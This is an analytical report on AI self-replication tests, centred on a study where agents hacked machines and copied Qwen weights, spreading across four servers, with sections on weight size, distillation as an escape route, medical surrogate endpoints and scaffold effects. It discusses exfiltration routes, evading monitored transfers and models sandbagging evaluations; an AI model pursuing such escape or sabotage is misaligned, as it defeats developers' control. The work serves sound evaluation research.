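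The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models cannot reach theirs, so Air and colleagues put the files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the agent's machine and told the agent to copy them. They left out runs in which the agent refused the task. The table gives their counts, along with the rates when refusals count as failures.

| Model doing the copying | Weights copied | Success, refusals excluded | Success, refusals included |
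|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
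| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |

Rates that exclude refusals are better evidence of capability, but excluding refusals changes some comparisons. Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, as both succeeded in 33% of the runs they attempted. With refusals included, the small Qwen model succeeded almost twice as often as GPT-5.4. The attempted runs are also not a random sample, because whether a model refused depended partly on how the prompt presented the task. Each model's rate therefore gives more weight to the wordings it accepted more often.

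Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could attack another machine and copy itself again. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 9% of non-refusing runs against a second target and 6% against a third. The researchers also prepared four machines for a separate demonstration. After a single prompt and with no human help, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to the others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

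The study therefore updates what Pan and colleagues said about public payloads. A copy of Qwen that Claude had installed could try to replicate further, but only with Qwen's abilities. If Opus 4.6 succeeds at the first step 81% of the time and the copy then does as well as Qwen's copies did against the second target, the chance of completing both steps is about 0.81 × 0.09, or 7%. A copy of Opus 4.6 itself might do far better, but the study could not test that.

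Air and colleagues acknowledge that the break-in was easy. Each application had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall or software that detects intruders, and each stored login details for the whole machine where a successful attacker would find them. The agents also didn't have to look for a target. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding a vulnerable server with large enough GPUs. However, they did not tune the scaffold to particular Qwen models or train any model for the task, and either could raise the success rates.

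Press coverage has not always distinguished between models copying their own weights and models copying another model's. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes agents copying their own parameters and later gives Claude's success rate as above 80%, without mentioning that Claude copied Qwen's weights. A reader could easily conclude that Claude had replicated itself at that rate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* does explain that the API models ran Qwen's weights to simulate replication.

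### Why 81% against 19% is not a fair comparison

The two sets of runs differed in several ways besides whose weights the agent copied, so the gap between their headline rates does not by itself show that copying another model's weights is much easier than copying one's own. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are roughly 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and 10% to 33% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

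The most obvious change is that a different model does the copying. The three Claude models copied the same Qwen weights in the same scaffold, with success rates from 6% to 81%. Switching between Claude models can therefore change the success rate by more than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Qwen. Opus 4.5, at 16%, did slightly worse with Qwen's weights than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did with its own.

The scaffolds also differed. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B ran in Codex CLI, an existing command-line coding agent, while Claude and GPT ran in a simple custom scaffold with one tool for entering commands. A Claude or GPT agent did the whole job in one session. The Qwen agent had to start a second agent and hand the copying over to it, because it would otherwise have run out of context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). The biggest loss in the Qwen runs came at this handover, so some of the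 gap could come from poor delegation rather than from whose weights were being copied.

The instructions also differed. The sample prompts for Claude and GPT name the Qwen model and mention that the target has GPUs and internet access, while the default Qwen prompt refers only to the model weights on the agent's current machine. But the Qwen agents had the advantage of being able to inspect a working installation, because their machine was already serving the model they had to copy.

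A fair comparison would use one open-weight model in one scaffold, copying its own weights in half the runs and a similar model's weights in the other half. This would require many more runs than Air and colleagues had. For example, if the true success rates were 19% and 33%, an evaluator would need about 150 non-refusing runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

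Such an experiment would probably find only a small effect. An inference server loads a weights file the same way whether or not the agent itself runs on those weights. The copying model might know the quirks of its own model family a little better, or might refuse more often if it realised the file held its own weights. The important differences between Qwen's weights and Claude's are that Claude's are secret, probably much larger, and meant for software that Anthropic has not published.

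The downloads in the Palisade study show how much the secrecy of a model's weights can matter. In most successful runs, the agent copied the files from its own machine, as the researchers intended. In a smaller share, most often when the agent was Opus 4.6, it noticed without any prompting that the same model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded the weights from there. This was a sensible solution to the task as set, but Opus 4.6 could not download its own weights from anywhere. The method is realistic for an open-weight model. Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that an AI worm could either carry its weights along or download them again from a public site.

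To rule out this shortcut, an evaluator can slightly retrain the public payload before the test so that it gives a particular answer to a secret question. A fresh download would then give the wrong answer, and so would an easier model of the kind o1 substituted. Blocking internet access would also work, but it would make installing the necessary software much harder and so change the task in another way.

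### What the swap keeps and drops

The deployment task with a public payload keeps a good deal of the work that comes after an escape:

- **Installing.** The agent has to get an inference server and its many dependencies working on a machine that it has not seen before.
- **Configuring.** It has to fit the model into the available memory, divide it between GPUs if necessary, and connect a scaffold.
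- **Checking.** It has to notice when the server has failed or is giving nonsense, find out why and try again.

These are real skills that models often lacked until recently. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 broke into the target in nearly all the runs where they didn't refuse, but they never got a copied model to produce a response.

The most important step that the swap leaves out is gaining access to the weights. RepliBench, a test suite from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes an agent's ability to extract its own weights from a controlled environment from its ability to deploy itself on new machines. In the Palisade test, the weights were already on the agent's machine. The break-in tested hacking, but not the hacking needed to steal weights, because the agent attacked the machine that would receive the weights and nothing protected the machine that held them.

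Serving software is a less obvious omission, since a leading company may not use the free inference software that runs popular public models. In a 2025 account of faults in its service (quoted in Willison, 2025), Anthropic said that Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own optimisations. It also said that it does not usually publish this much detail about its infrastructure. An agent that had stolen only the weights would have to steal the serving software too or write a replacement.

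The same faults show that it can be hard to tell whether a copy is working properly. One of them, a compiler error, affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, even though Anthropic's own engineers were running the model (InfoQ, 2025). A badly configured copy can answer a greeting and still perform much worse than the original on difficult work. Both the Fudan and the Palisade tests would have counted such a copy as a success, although in the Palisade runs where the copy went on to attack another machine, it had to do more than answer a greeting.

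The software obstacle may also be shrinking. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Mythos Preview wrote almost all of the low-level code needed to bring one model to a new type of AMD chip. It got prompt processing working in about three days, for a job that Anthropic said could previously take up to 12 months. Prompt processing is only part of serving a model, and Anthropic's staff could presumably give Mythos Preview all the internal code and documentation it needed, which a thief might not have. Still, an evaluator should no longer assume that unpublished serving software would stop a model this capable for long.

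### Five terabytes instead of 119 gigabytes

Size is the easiest of these differences to quantify. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 GB, close to one byte for each of its 122 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Air and colleagues ran it on two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

Developers rarely publish the size of the strongest closed models, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some are thought to have upwards of 5 trillion parameters. If a closed model had exactly 5 trillion and used one byte for each, its weights would take up 5 TB, about 42 times as much as Qwen's. The weights alone would need at least 63 GPUs of the same type, with 80 GB of memory each, and the server would need further memory to handle requests. Copying the weights over a connection of 1 gigabit per second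 would take about 11 hours, compared with about 16 minutes for Qwen's.

Copying a larger open-weight model would reduce the gap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) gives its download size as 1.56 TB.

| Payload | Size of the weights | 80 GB GPUs for the weights alone | Transfer at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 2 | 16 minutes |
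| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 20 | 3.5 hours |
| Illustrative closed model | 5 TB | 63 | 11 hours |

Kimi K3 needs little more than half a byte per parameter because its developer trained it to work with less precise numbers. If the closed model could be compressed to the same degree, it would take up about 2.8 TB, which would require 35 GPUs to hold and a little over six hours to copy. Newer GPUs with more memory would reduce the number needed. These figures are rough, but no plausible estimate makes the Palisade payload similar in size to a leading closed model.

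The difference also changes the kind of work involved. GPU servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so an agent could run Qwen on part of one machine but would need eight machines for the illustrative closed model. It would have to split the model across them and keep the connections fast enough for the model to be usable. An agent that has only deployed a model on one server has not shown that it can do this. In the Palisade study, running out of time during the transfer was already a common reason for failure after the break-in, with weights of 119 GB or less.

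Transfer time matters mostly because it gives the developer a chance to notice. The weights can move only as fast as the developer lets data leave its network, which may be much slower than 1 gigabit per second. At a tenth of that speed, the 5 TB would take more than four and a half days. Experts who spoke to Live Science thought that moving even hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine in companies that work with AI models, so this one might not stand out. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on how the developer monitors outgoing data.

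Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that self-replication by a model as powerful as Claude Mythos was not currently feasible because of the resources it would need. This seems too strong if he meant only the cost. Air and colleagues put the price of two suitable GPUs at $5 to $8 an hour, so 63 would cost about $4,000 to $6,000 a day. A successful criminal could pay that for some time. Renting so many GPUs together without attracting questions would be harder, and getting the weights would be harder still.

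### Could a smaller model escape instead?

Air and colleagues think a capable system could lower these barriers. It could use more efficient inference software, replace itself with a smaller public model, or train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which is called distillation. A distilled model might run on a single GPU, and its creator would need only the large model's answers. For an agent in a company's network, collecting text would be far less conspicuous than moving terabytes of weights.

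This reply is serious because small models have become quite capable. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one GPU and succeeded in a third of its non-refusing runs, much better than Opus 4 did a year after its release. Zhou and Freeman's experiments at Anthropic concern models small enough to run on cheap household devices. Evaluators would therefore be wrong to treat 63 GPUs as the minimum for any dangerous escape.

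An agent that installs a smaller public model has deployed a substitute rather than copied itself, so the size of its own weights is irrelevant. The Palisade results for Claude support the claim that an agent can do this better than they support any claim about weight theft. Opus 4.6 took a model it could obtain, installed it on a machine it had broken into, and got it to respond in most attempts.

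A distilled model is between a stand-in and a true copy. It would inherit some of the large model's behaviour, but it would usually be weaker and might not share whatever aims led the original to make it. The agent would also have to collect many answers from the large model, obtain training hardware and train the small model successfully. Neither the Fudan nor the Palisade test includes any of this work, so a high score on either is little evidence that an agent could do it. An evaluator worried about distillation would have to test it separately and measure how much of the original's ability the smaller model keeps.

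## When a substitute licenses a conclusion: lessons from surrogate endpoints in medicine

A test can leave out much of a problem and still support a conclusion about it. Doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs to prevent strokes and heart attacks, but they rarely wait for a ten-year count of strokes before accepting that a new drug works. They check whether it lowers blood pressure, which serves as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Surrogates let researchers run smaller, shorter trials. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Medical researchers can often check a surrogate against the real outcome later, so they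 have learned a good deal about when surrogates mislead.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Patients with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed them, including encainide and flecainide, and these drugs therefore seemed likely to save lives. According to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020), doctors gave drugs of this class to hundreds of thousands of patients a year because of their effect on heart rhythm.

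The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. The researchers recruited patients who had recently had a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They kept only those whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

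| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The death rate was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial early. Of the 37 additional deaths, 27 were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

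The researchers had selected only patients in whom the drugs had already worked on the surrogate, so counting heartbeats more carefully would not have revealed the danger. Similarly, repeating a deployment test a hundred times provides no more evidence about whether a model can steal weights, because the extra runs test only deployment.

### Prentice's criteria

In the year CAST's preliminary results came out, *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition of a surrogate, under which a test of whether the treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. Prentice turned this definition into conditions that researchers could check. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) restates these conditions in simpler notation.

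Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S(t) the patient's surrogate measurements up to time t, and λ_T(t) the death rate at time t among patients still alive. The central condition, which could be called capture, is

λ_T(t | S(t), Z) = λ_T(t | S(t)).

In words, once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help to predict death. Everything that the treatment does to survival goes through the surrogate. The surrogate also has to predict the outcome:

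λ_T(t | S(t)) ≠ λ_T(t).

Prentice also required that a treatment's effects on the surrogate not cancel each other out and leave the average risk of death unchanged.

The extra heartbeats met the prediction condition, so doctors trusted them as a surrogate. They failed the capture condition badly, because a patient with few extra heartbeats on flecainide was in more danger than a patient with equally few who was not taking the drug.

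Capture is hard to achieve even when the surrogate is closely related to the outcome. Prentice discussed comparing screening programmes by diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths. For this substitution to work, screening must make no difference to the death rate among women without such a diagnosis, so "advanced" has to include nearly every cancer that might kill. Screening must also make no difference to the death rate among women with the diagnosis, which favours a narrow definition under which they are all about equally ill. Defining success in a deployment test creates a similar conflict. If only a flawless unaided installation counts, some agents that fail will still be dangerous, but if partial progress counts, the agents that pass will differ widely in how dangerous they are.

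To apply the capture condition to AI, an evaluator can put the identity of the model in place of the treatment. Let S be the result of the deployment test and T whether the model could steal its own weights. Capture then requires

P(T | S, model) = P(T | S),

so that once the evaluator knows the score, learning which model earned it gives no further information about theft. This is clearly false. Two models could both succeed in eight runs out of ten while one of them was far better at breaking into computers, or had a developer who guarded its weights less carefully. The condition is much more plausible if T is whether an open-weight model can copy itself, although the size of the model would probably still matter.

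### Why surrogates fail

In 1996, Fleming and DeMets gave a well-known explanation of such failures, based on the causal routes between a disease, a treatment and an outcome. They returned to it with Psaty in the 2020 article. Sometimes the surrogate is only a by-product of the disease, so changing it does nothing for the patient. Sometimes the disease causes harm through several routes and the surrogate reflects only one. A treatment can also have effects unrelated to its intended purpose, as the drugs in CAST evidently did. The CAST researchers discovered the deaths only because they had counted deaths, and they still could not explain them when they published the final analysis in 1991.

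The same reasoning applies when a developer changes a model to make it safer. Suppose a developer removes every tutorial on inference servers from the training data, and the next model fails the deployment test. The change has improved the surrogate result, but the new model may be as good as the old one at finding security flaws and stealing files, and with more time it might work out the installation from the software's error messages. Training on cybersecurity exercises could also make a model much better at theft without changing its deployment score.

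Because nobody can be sure of having found every causal route, DeMets and colleagues also want researchers to compare many completed trials. Patients whose tumours shrink on a cancer drug usually live longer than patients whose tumours don't, but this could be because healthier patients both respond better and live longer. It doesn't show that a drug that shrinks more tumours will extend more lives. To find that out, researchers have to check across trials whether drugs with larger effects on tumours also have larger effects on survival.

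In cancer trials, a drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint often does not reliably predict its effect on survival. DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. The correlation between a drug's effect on tumour response and its effect on survival was only 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of surrogates in cancer trials, in which 52% of the surrogates had a trial-level correlation with survival of 0.7 or less and only 23% reached 0.85.

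Blood pressure has been a much better surrogate. Manyara and colleagues point to an analysis of 123 trials of blood pressure drugs, with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. But they warn that this may not hold for renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys. Prentice had already noted that blood pressure would be a poor surrogate for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Evidence that validates a surrogate for one kind of treatment may not apply to another.

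Direct evidence has similar limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors wrongly applied CAST's result to patients with heart conditions the trial did not include.

### The dispute over accelerated approval

Despite the result of CAST, acting on a surrogate before validating it can be reasonable, because requiring validation first can also harm patients. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious condition on the basis of a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. Patients with few other options could die if they had to wait several years for survival data, and rare diseases may have too few patients for a large trial.

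Some of the drugs that patients got early this way were very good. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* mentions pembrolizumab, which became a standard treatment for melanoma and lung cancer. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for those aged 65 and over, gained a total of about 76,000 years of life from them.

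Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68.4% of the gains, and only 45.3% of the patients received a drug for a use in which it extended survival. Seventeen percent received drugs for uses that manufacturers later withdrew, though these groups could overlap. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* reports that the FDA gave olaparib, for example, early approval for certain ovarian cancers in 2014 because it shrank tumours in a study of 137 patients without a control group. A later randomised trial found that it worsened survival compared with chemotherapy, and the manufacturer withdrew it for that use.

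Critics object most strongly to what happens after accelerated approval. In a study summarised by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024), Liu and colleagues followed 46 cancer drugs for more than five years. Only 43% showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, yet the FDA converted 63% to regular approval. Naci and colleagues report that in more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory evidence also rested on surrogates. One reform proposed in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* is to require that the confirmatory trial already be under way when the FDA grants accelerated approval.

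An unvalidated surrogate can justify a provisional decision when waiting would do harm, provided that somebody later measures the real outcome and reverses the decision if necessary. Evaluators who have a week with a new model also need a quick, feasible test, and a deployment test is one. But when a developer releases a model because it failed that test, no confirmatory trial follows, and the developer can't recall weights that have already been stolen.

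### Arguing from failure

A drug company argues from success on a surrogate when it claims that patients will live longer because their tumours shrank. An AI developer who wants to show that a model is safe argues from failure, claiming that the model could not escape because it could not deploy another model. CAST showed that arguments from success can be wrong. The developer's argument depends on a different assumption, that any model able to escape would also be able to deploy another model.

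Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a substitute task supports a safety claim only if success on it is necessary for the dangerous task, so that a model which fails the substitute cannot do the dangerous task either. The inference fails if the model could take another route that the evaluators did not anticipate. Medical statisticians have a similar requirement, which Weir and Taylor call causal necessity: a treatment can affect the true outcome only if it has affected the surrogate.

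Weight theft in the narrow sense doesn't require deployment, since nobody has to load the stolen file. Deployment looks more necessary for an escape in which the stolen copy also runs. Even then, a human accomplice could install the model, or the model could take the developer's working setup along with the weights and have little left to configure. A model that relied on either method might fail a test on an empty server and still end up running outside the developer's control.

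Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could sometimes justify the assumption for misuse by people. The evaluators would need to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do, which is difficult but plausible. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how to justify the assumption for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might find a method that no human would think of and that doesn't require skill at the substitute.

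This last point seems right as an objection to certainty, but it shows less about probabilities. An evaluator could nearly always imagine some exotic route, and if that made a failed test worthless, almost no test could provide reassurance. A model that can't install well-documented software after many honest attempts is probably bad at most of the alternatives too. How much reassurance the failure gives depends on how often a capable model would fail, and Bayes' rule lets us calculate it.

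### What a pass and a failure are worth

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have the target capability, say the ability to steal their weights and run them elsewhere. An evaluator who picks one at random should start with a probability of 10% that it has the capability. Suppose that 95% of the models with the capability pass the deployment test, and that 60% of the models without it pass too, since installing a public model has become fairly routine. (All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured them for weight theft.)

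| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the target capability | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Models without it | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 635 | 365 | 1,000 |
| Share with the capability | 15% | 1.4% | 10% |

Writing C for the capability, Bayes' rule gives the same result for a pass:

P(C | pass) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90) ≈ 0.15.

A pass therefore raises the probability only from 10% to about 15%, because so many harmless models pass too. A failure lowers it to 1.4%. A pass multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and a failure divides them by 8, so a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass.

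Now suppose there is an alternative route, and because of it only 70% of the capable models pass. Of the 100 capable models, 30 now fail, along with the same 360 others. The probability after a failure is 30/390, or 7.7%, more than five times as high as before and not much lower than the 10% the evaluator started with. The evaluator couldn't detect this change from the test result, which is a failure in both cases. Repeating the test may not help, because a capable model that would rely on an accomplice for the installation, and is bad at installing software itself, will probably keep failing.

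The starting probability matters as well. If an evaluator had other reasons to think there was a 50% chance that the model could exfiltrate itself, a failed test would still leave an 11% chance, even with the original rates of 95% and 60%. A failed deployment test should therefore be much less reassuring for a model that has already shown great skill at breaking into systems than for a weak one.

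The test becomes less informative as models improve. The 60% pass rate among models without the target capability rises as more of them learn to deploy public models. If every model passes, with or without the capability, a pass leaves the probability of the capability at 10%, and the evaluator never sees a failure. The test was informative for the ARC Evals agents of 2023, but it is much less informative for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in most of its attempts at the harder Palisade task.

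An evaluator can respond by making the task harder, but the added difficulty has to come from something the dangerous task also requires. Splitting a very large model across several machines would qualify if the model under test is that large. A ten-minute time limit would add an unrealistic difficulty, because a real thief might have days, and it would make capable models fail too. Once no reasonable version of the task is hard enough, the developer has to base its safety argument on something else, most obviously the defences around the weights.

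### The missing validation study

If the claim is that an open-weight model can copy itself, evaluators could measure how results on the substitute task relate to results on the target task. They would have the model copy its own weights in some runs and another developer's model in the rest, assigning runs at random. The two sets of weights should be the same size, need the same amount of GPU memory and run on the same inference software. The scaffold, instructions, time limit and starting access should also be identical.

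Evaluators could also vary what they tell the model, describing the weights as its own in half the runs of each condition and as another model's in the other half. This would separate the effect of the files from the effect of the description, which might change how often the model refuses. Measuring the average effect of the files would not require more runs, because every run would contribute to both comparisons.

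Suppose the model's true success rates are 80% with one set of weights and 60% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the evaluators would need approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

runs in each condition, or about 80. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. If the model refuses a fifth of the time, they would have to start about 100.

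Finding no significant difference would not show that the two tasks are equally hard. With 80 runs in each condition and a success rate of 70% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 14 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take roughly 650 runs in each condition. The evaluators should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

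Evaluators also need to test more than one model. A single model could show that the choice of weights makes little difference to that model, but to use the substitute on new models, evaluators need to know whether models that do well on it also do well at copying themselves. Medical researchers make a similar comparison across trials. If the correlation across 14 models were 0.9, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.71 to 0.97, which just excludes the range that the cancer review counted as low. The evaluators could then leave out each model in turn and check how well the other 13 predict its result. They should choose models of fairly similar general ability, so that differences in overall strength don't produce the correlation.

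Such a study would take 14 × 2 × 80 = 2,240 runs. If each run lasted two hours and used two machines, each costing the $5 to $8 an hour that Air and colleagues quote for a pair of suitable GPUs, the hardware would cost about $45,000 to $72,000. A government institute or a large AI company could afford that.

Neither the Fudan nor the Palisade study made this comparison. The Fudan systems copied only themselves. The Palisade study included models copying their own weights and models copying another model's, but the two cases used different copying models and scaffolds. Both groups already have most of the equipment and software they would need to make the comparison.

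Even with a good result, the study would not have tested access to guarded weights, because every model would start with the files in an ordinary folder. The study would validate the substitute for self-copying, and an evaluator who then used it for weight theft would be making the mistake that Manyara and colleagues warn about with renal denervation. The evidence would be weaker still for a closed model that needs different serving software and dozens of GPUs.

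### Where the medical comparison breaks down

The most serious difference is that medical researchers can eventually check a surrogate by counting deaths, as the CAST researchers did. Even a slow confirmatory trial usually produces an answer. There is no safe equivalent of such a trial for weight theft, and a developer might learn only from the theft itself that its surrogate had failed.

The medical theory also concerns differences between treatments. In a randomised trial, a placebo group shows what would have happened without the drug. An evaluator usually wants to know what a single model can do, and has no placebo group. The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as the treatment before applying Prentice's conditions. The most natural choice is some change in training, with the same model compared before and after it.

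There are also far fewer models than patients, and they are less independent of each other because many share training data or descend from the same earlier model. By the time evaluators have validated a substitute on this year's models, next year's may differ from them as much as one class of drugs differs from another. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model might deliberately do badly on an evaluation, whereas a tumour can't deliberately change size to affect a trial's result.

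Evaluators have some advantages over medical researchers. They can run the same model hundreds of times from an identical starting point and change one thing at a time, which no doctor can do with a patient. They also have a record of every command, so they can often find the step at which a failed run went wrong, whereas the CAST researchers could not tell why their patients had died.

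## How the scaffold and test environment change what is measured

A record of every command often shows that a run failed for reasons outside the model. For example, the agent on the rented server might fail because its scaffold stops any command after 60 seconds, while the inference server needs three minutes to load the weights. In that case, the model chose the right command and would probably have succeeded with a longer time limit.

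A score reflects the model, the scaffold and the environment together. A weak scaffold can hide a model's ability, while a very helpful one can do part of the task for it, for instance by including a tool that installs an inference server in a single step. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability, and poor elicitation is a common source of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

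The right scaffold depends on the claim being tested. A model that tried to steal its weights while working inside a company would start with that company's scaffold, though it might write itself a better one, so evaluators testing for this should at least include the company's scaffold. A criminal who wanted an agent to spread a public model could choose any scaffold and spend months improving it, so evaluators testing for that should look for the best scaffold available.

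### One model in several scaffolds

To isolate the effect of the scaffold, *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source coding agents on the same 300 software issues. The agents all used OpenAI's GPT-4o but differed in their prompts, tools and ways of working. The best agent solved 147 issues, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. In total, 184 issues were solved by at least one agent, but only 52 were solved by all five.

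An evaluator who tried only the best agent would have missed 37 issues that GPT-4o solved in some other scaffold, and one who tried only the weakest would have missed 82.

Some of this is probably luck, because Hao and colleagues do not mention repeated runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving an issue, five identical copies will all solve it only 1 time in 32, but at least one will solve it 31 times in 32. Five runs of a single scaffold would also have solved more issues in total than the best of those runs. But luck is a poor explanation for the gap between 147 and 102.

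A small omission in a scaffold can make an agent fail despite good work. Hao and colleagues noticed that agents often saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Adding a step to check the submission first raised one agent's pass rate by more than 2%.

In the main experiment, a strong AI model read an agent's transcripts and rewrote its scaffold. With GPT-5 mini doing the tasks, the rewritten scaffolds averaged 66% across 13 sets of tasks, compared with 61% for the best alternative method. The experiment used about 20 tasks from each set to improve the scaffold and the rest to measure the result. Evaluators could use the same method to improve elicitation with little human labour, if they also keep the two groups of tasks separate.

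In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, testing seven models in each of three scaffolds on 89 tasks. In these tasks an agent works through a command line, as it would when installing a model. The table gives the pass rates.

| Model | MiniSWE | OpenHands | Terminus2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Devstral 2 | 36% | 31% | 41% |
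| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 35% | 43% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 40% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in two of the scaffolds and joint third in Terminus2. Its improvement from 19% to 40% is larger than chance would easily produce with 89 tasks, though GPT-5's from 34% to 45% could be chance. Kimi's and Qwen's scores hardly changed. Because the scaffold's effect varies so much between models, an evaluator cannot correct for a weak scaffold by adding a standard number of points.

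The real differences between scaffolds may be larger than these. Of 5,040 planned runs, 1,197 crashed or never finished, mostly because of faults in the infrastructure or the scaffold. Zhao and colleagues excluded these runs, which made sense because they were studying the agents' own mistakes. But an evaluator who does the same will overrate a scaffold that often crashes.

All the models in these two comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may need less help. In the Palisade study, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 did well as a single agent, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed a second agent. But one strong result in a simple scaffold doesn't rule out that a better scaffold would have improved it.

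### Scaffolds in replication tests

The three tools in the Fudan test's scaffold let the agent run a command, read messages from a program running in the background, and declare the task finished. The second tool matters because an inference server keeps running until somebody stops it, so a scaffold that waited for every command to finish would hang as soon as the agent started the server.

The scaffold stored the conversation so far in a list and dropped the oldest parts when the list outgrew the model's context. The Gemma models in the test had room for only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 128,000 for many of the others. A Gemma agent could therefore easily lose the early output that showed where its files were.

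Before each action, the model also had to write down how it understood the situation, what it still lacked, what it had learned, and a plan for the next three steps. Pan and colleagues thought the plan might improve long-term strategy. They also suspected that earlier evaluations by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others had failed to bring out the models' full abilities.

They may be right, but their experiment can't confirm it, because they gave every model the complete scaffold and never removed a part to see what changed. Comparing their results with the earlier evaluations can't confirm it either, because the models and task were different. Testing the effect of removing a part would take more than their ten attempts per model. If removing the planning step reduced successes from seven to three, the difference could still be due to chance.

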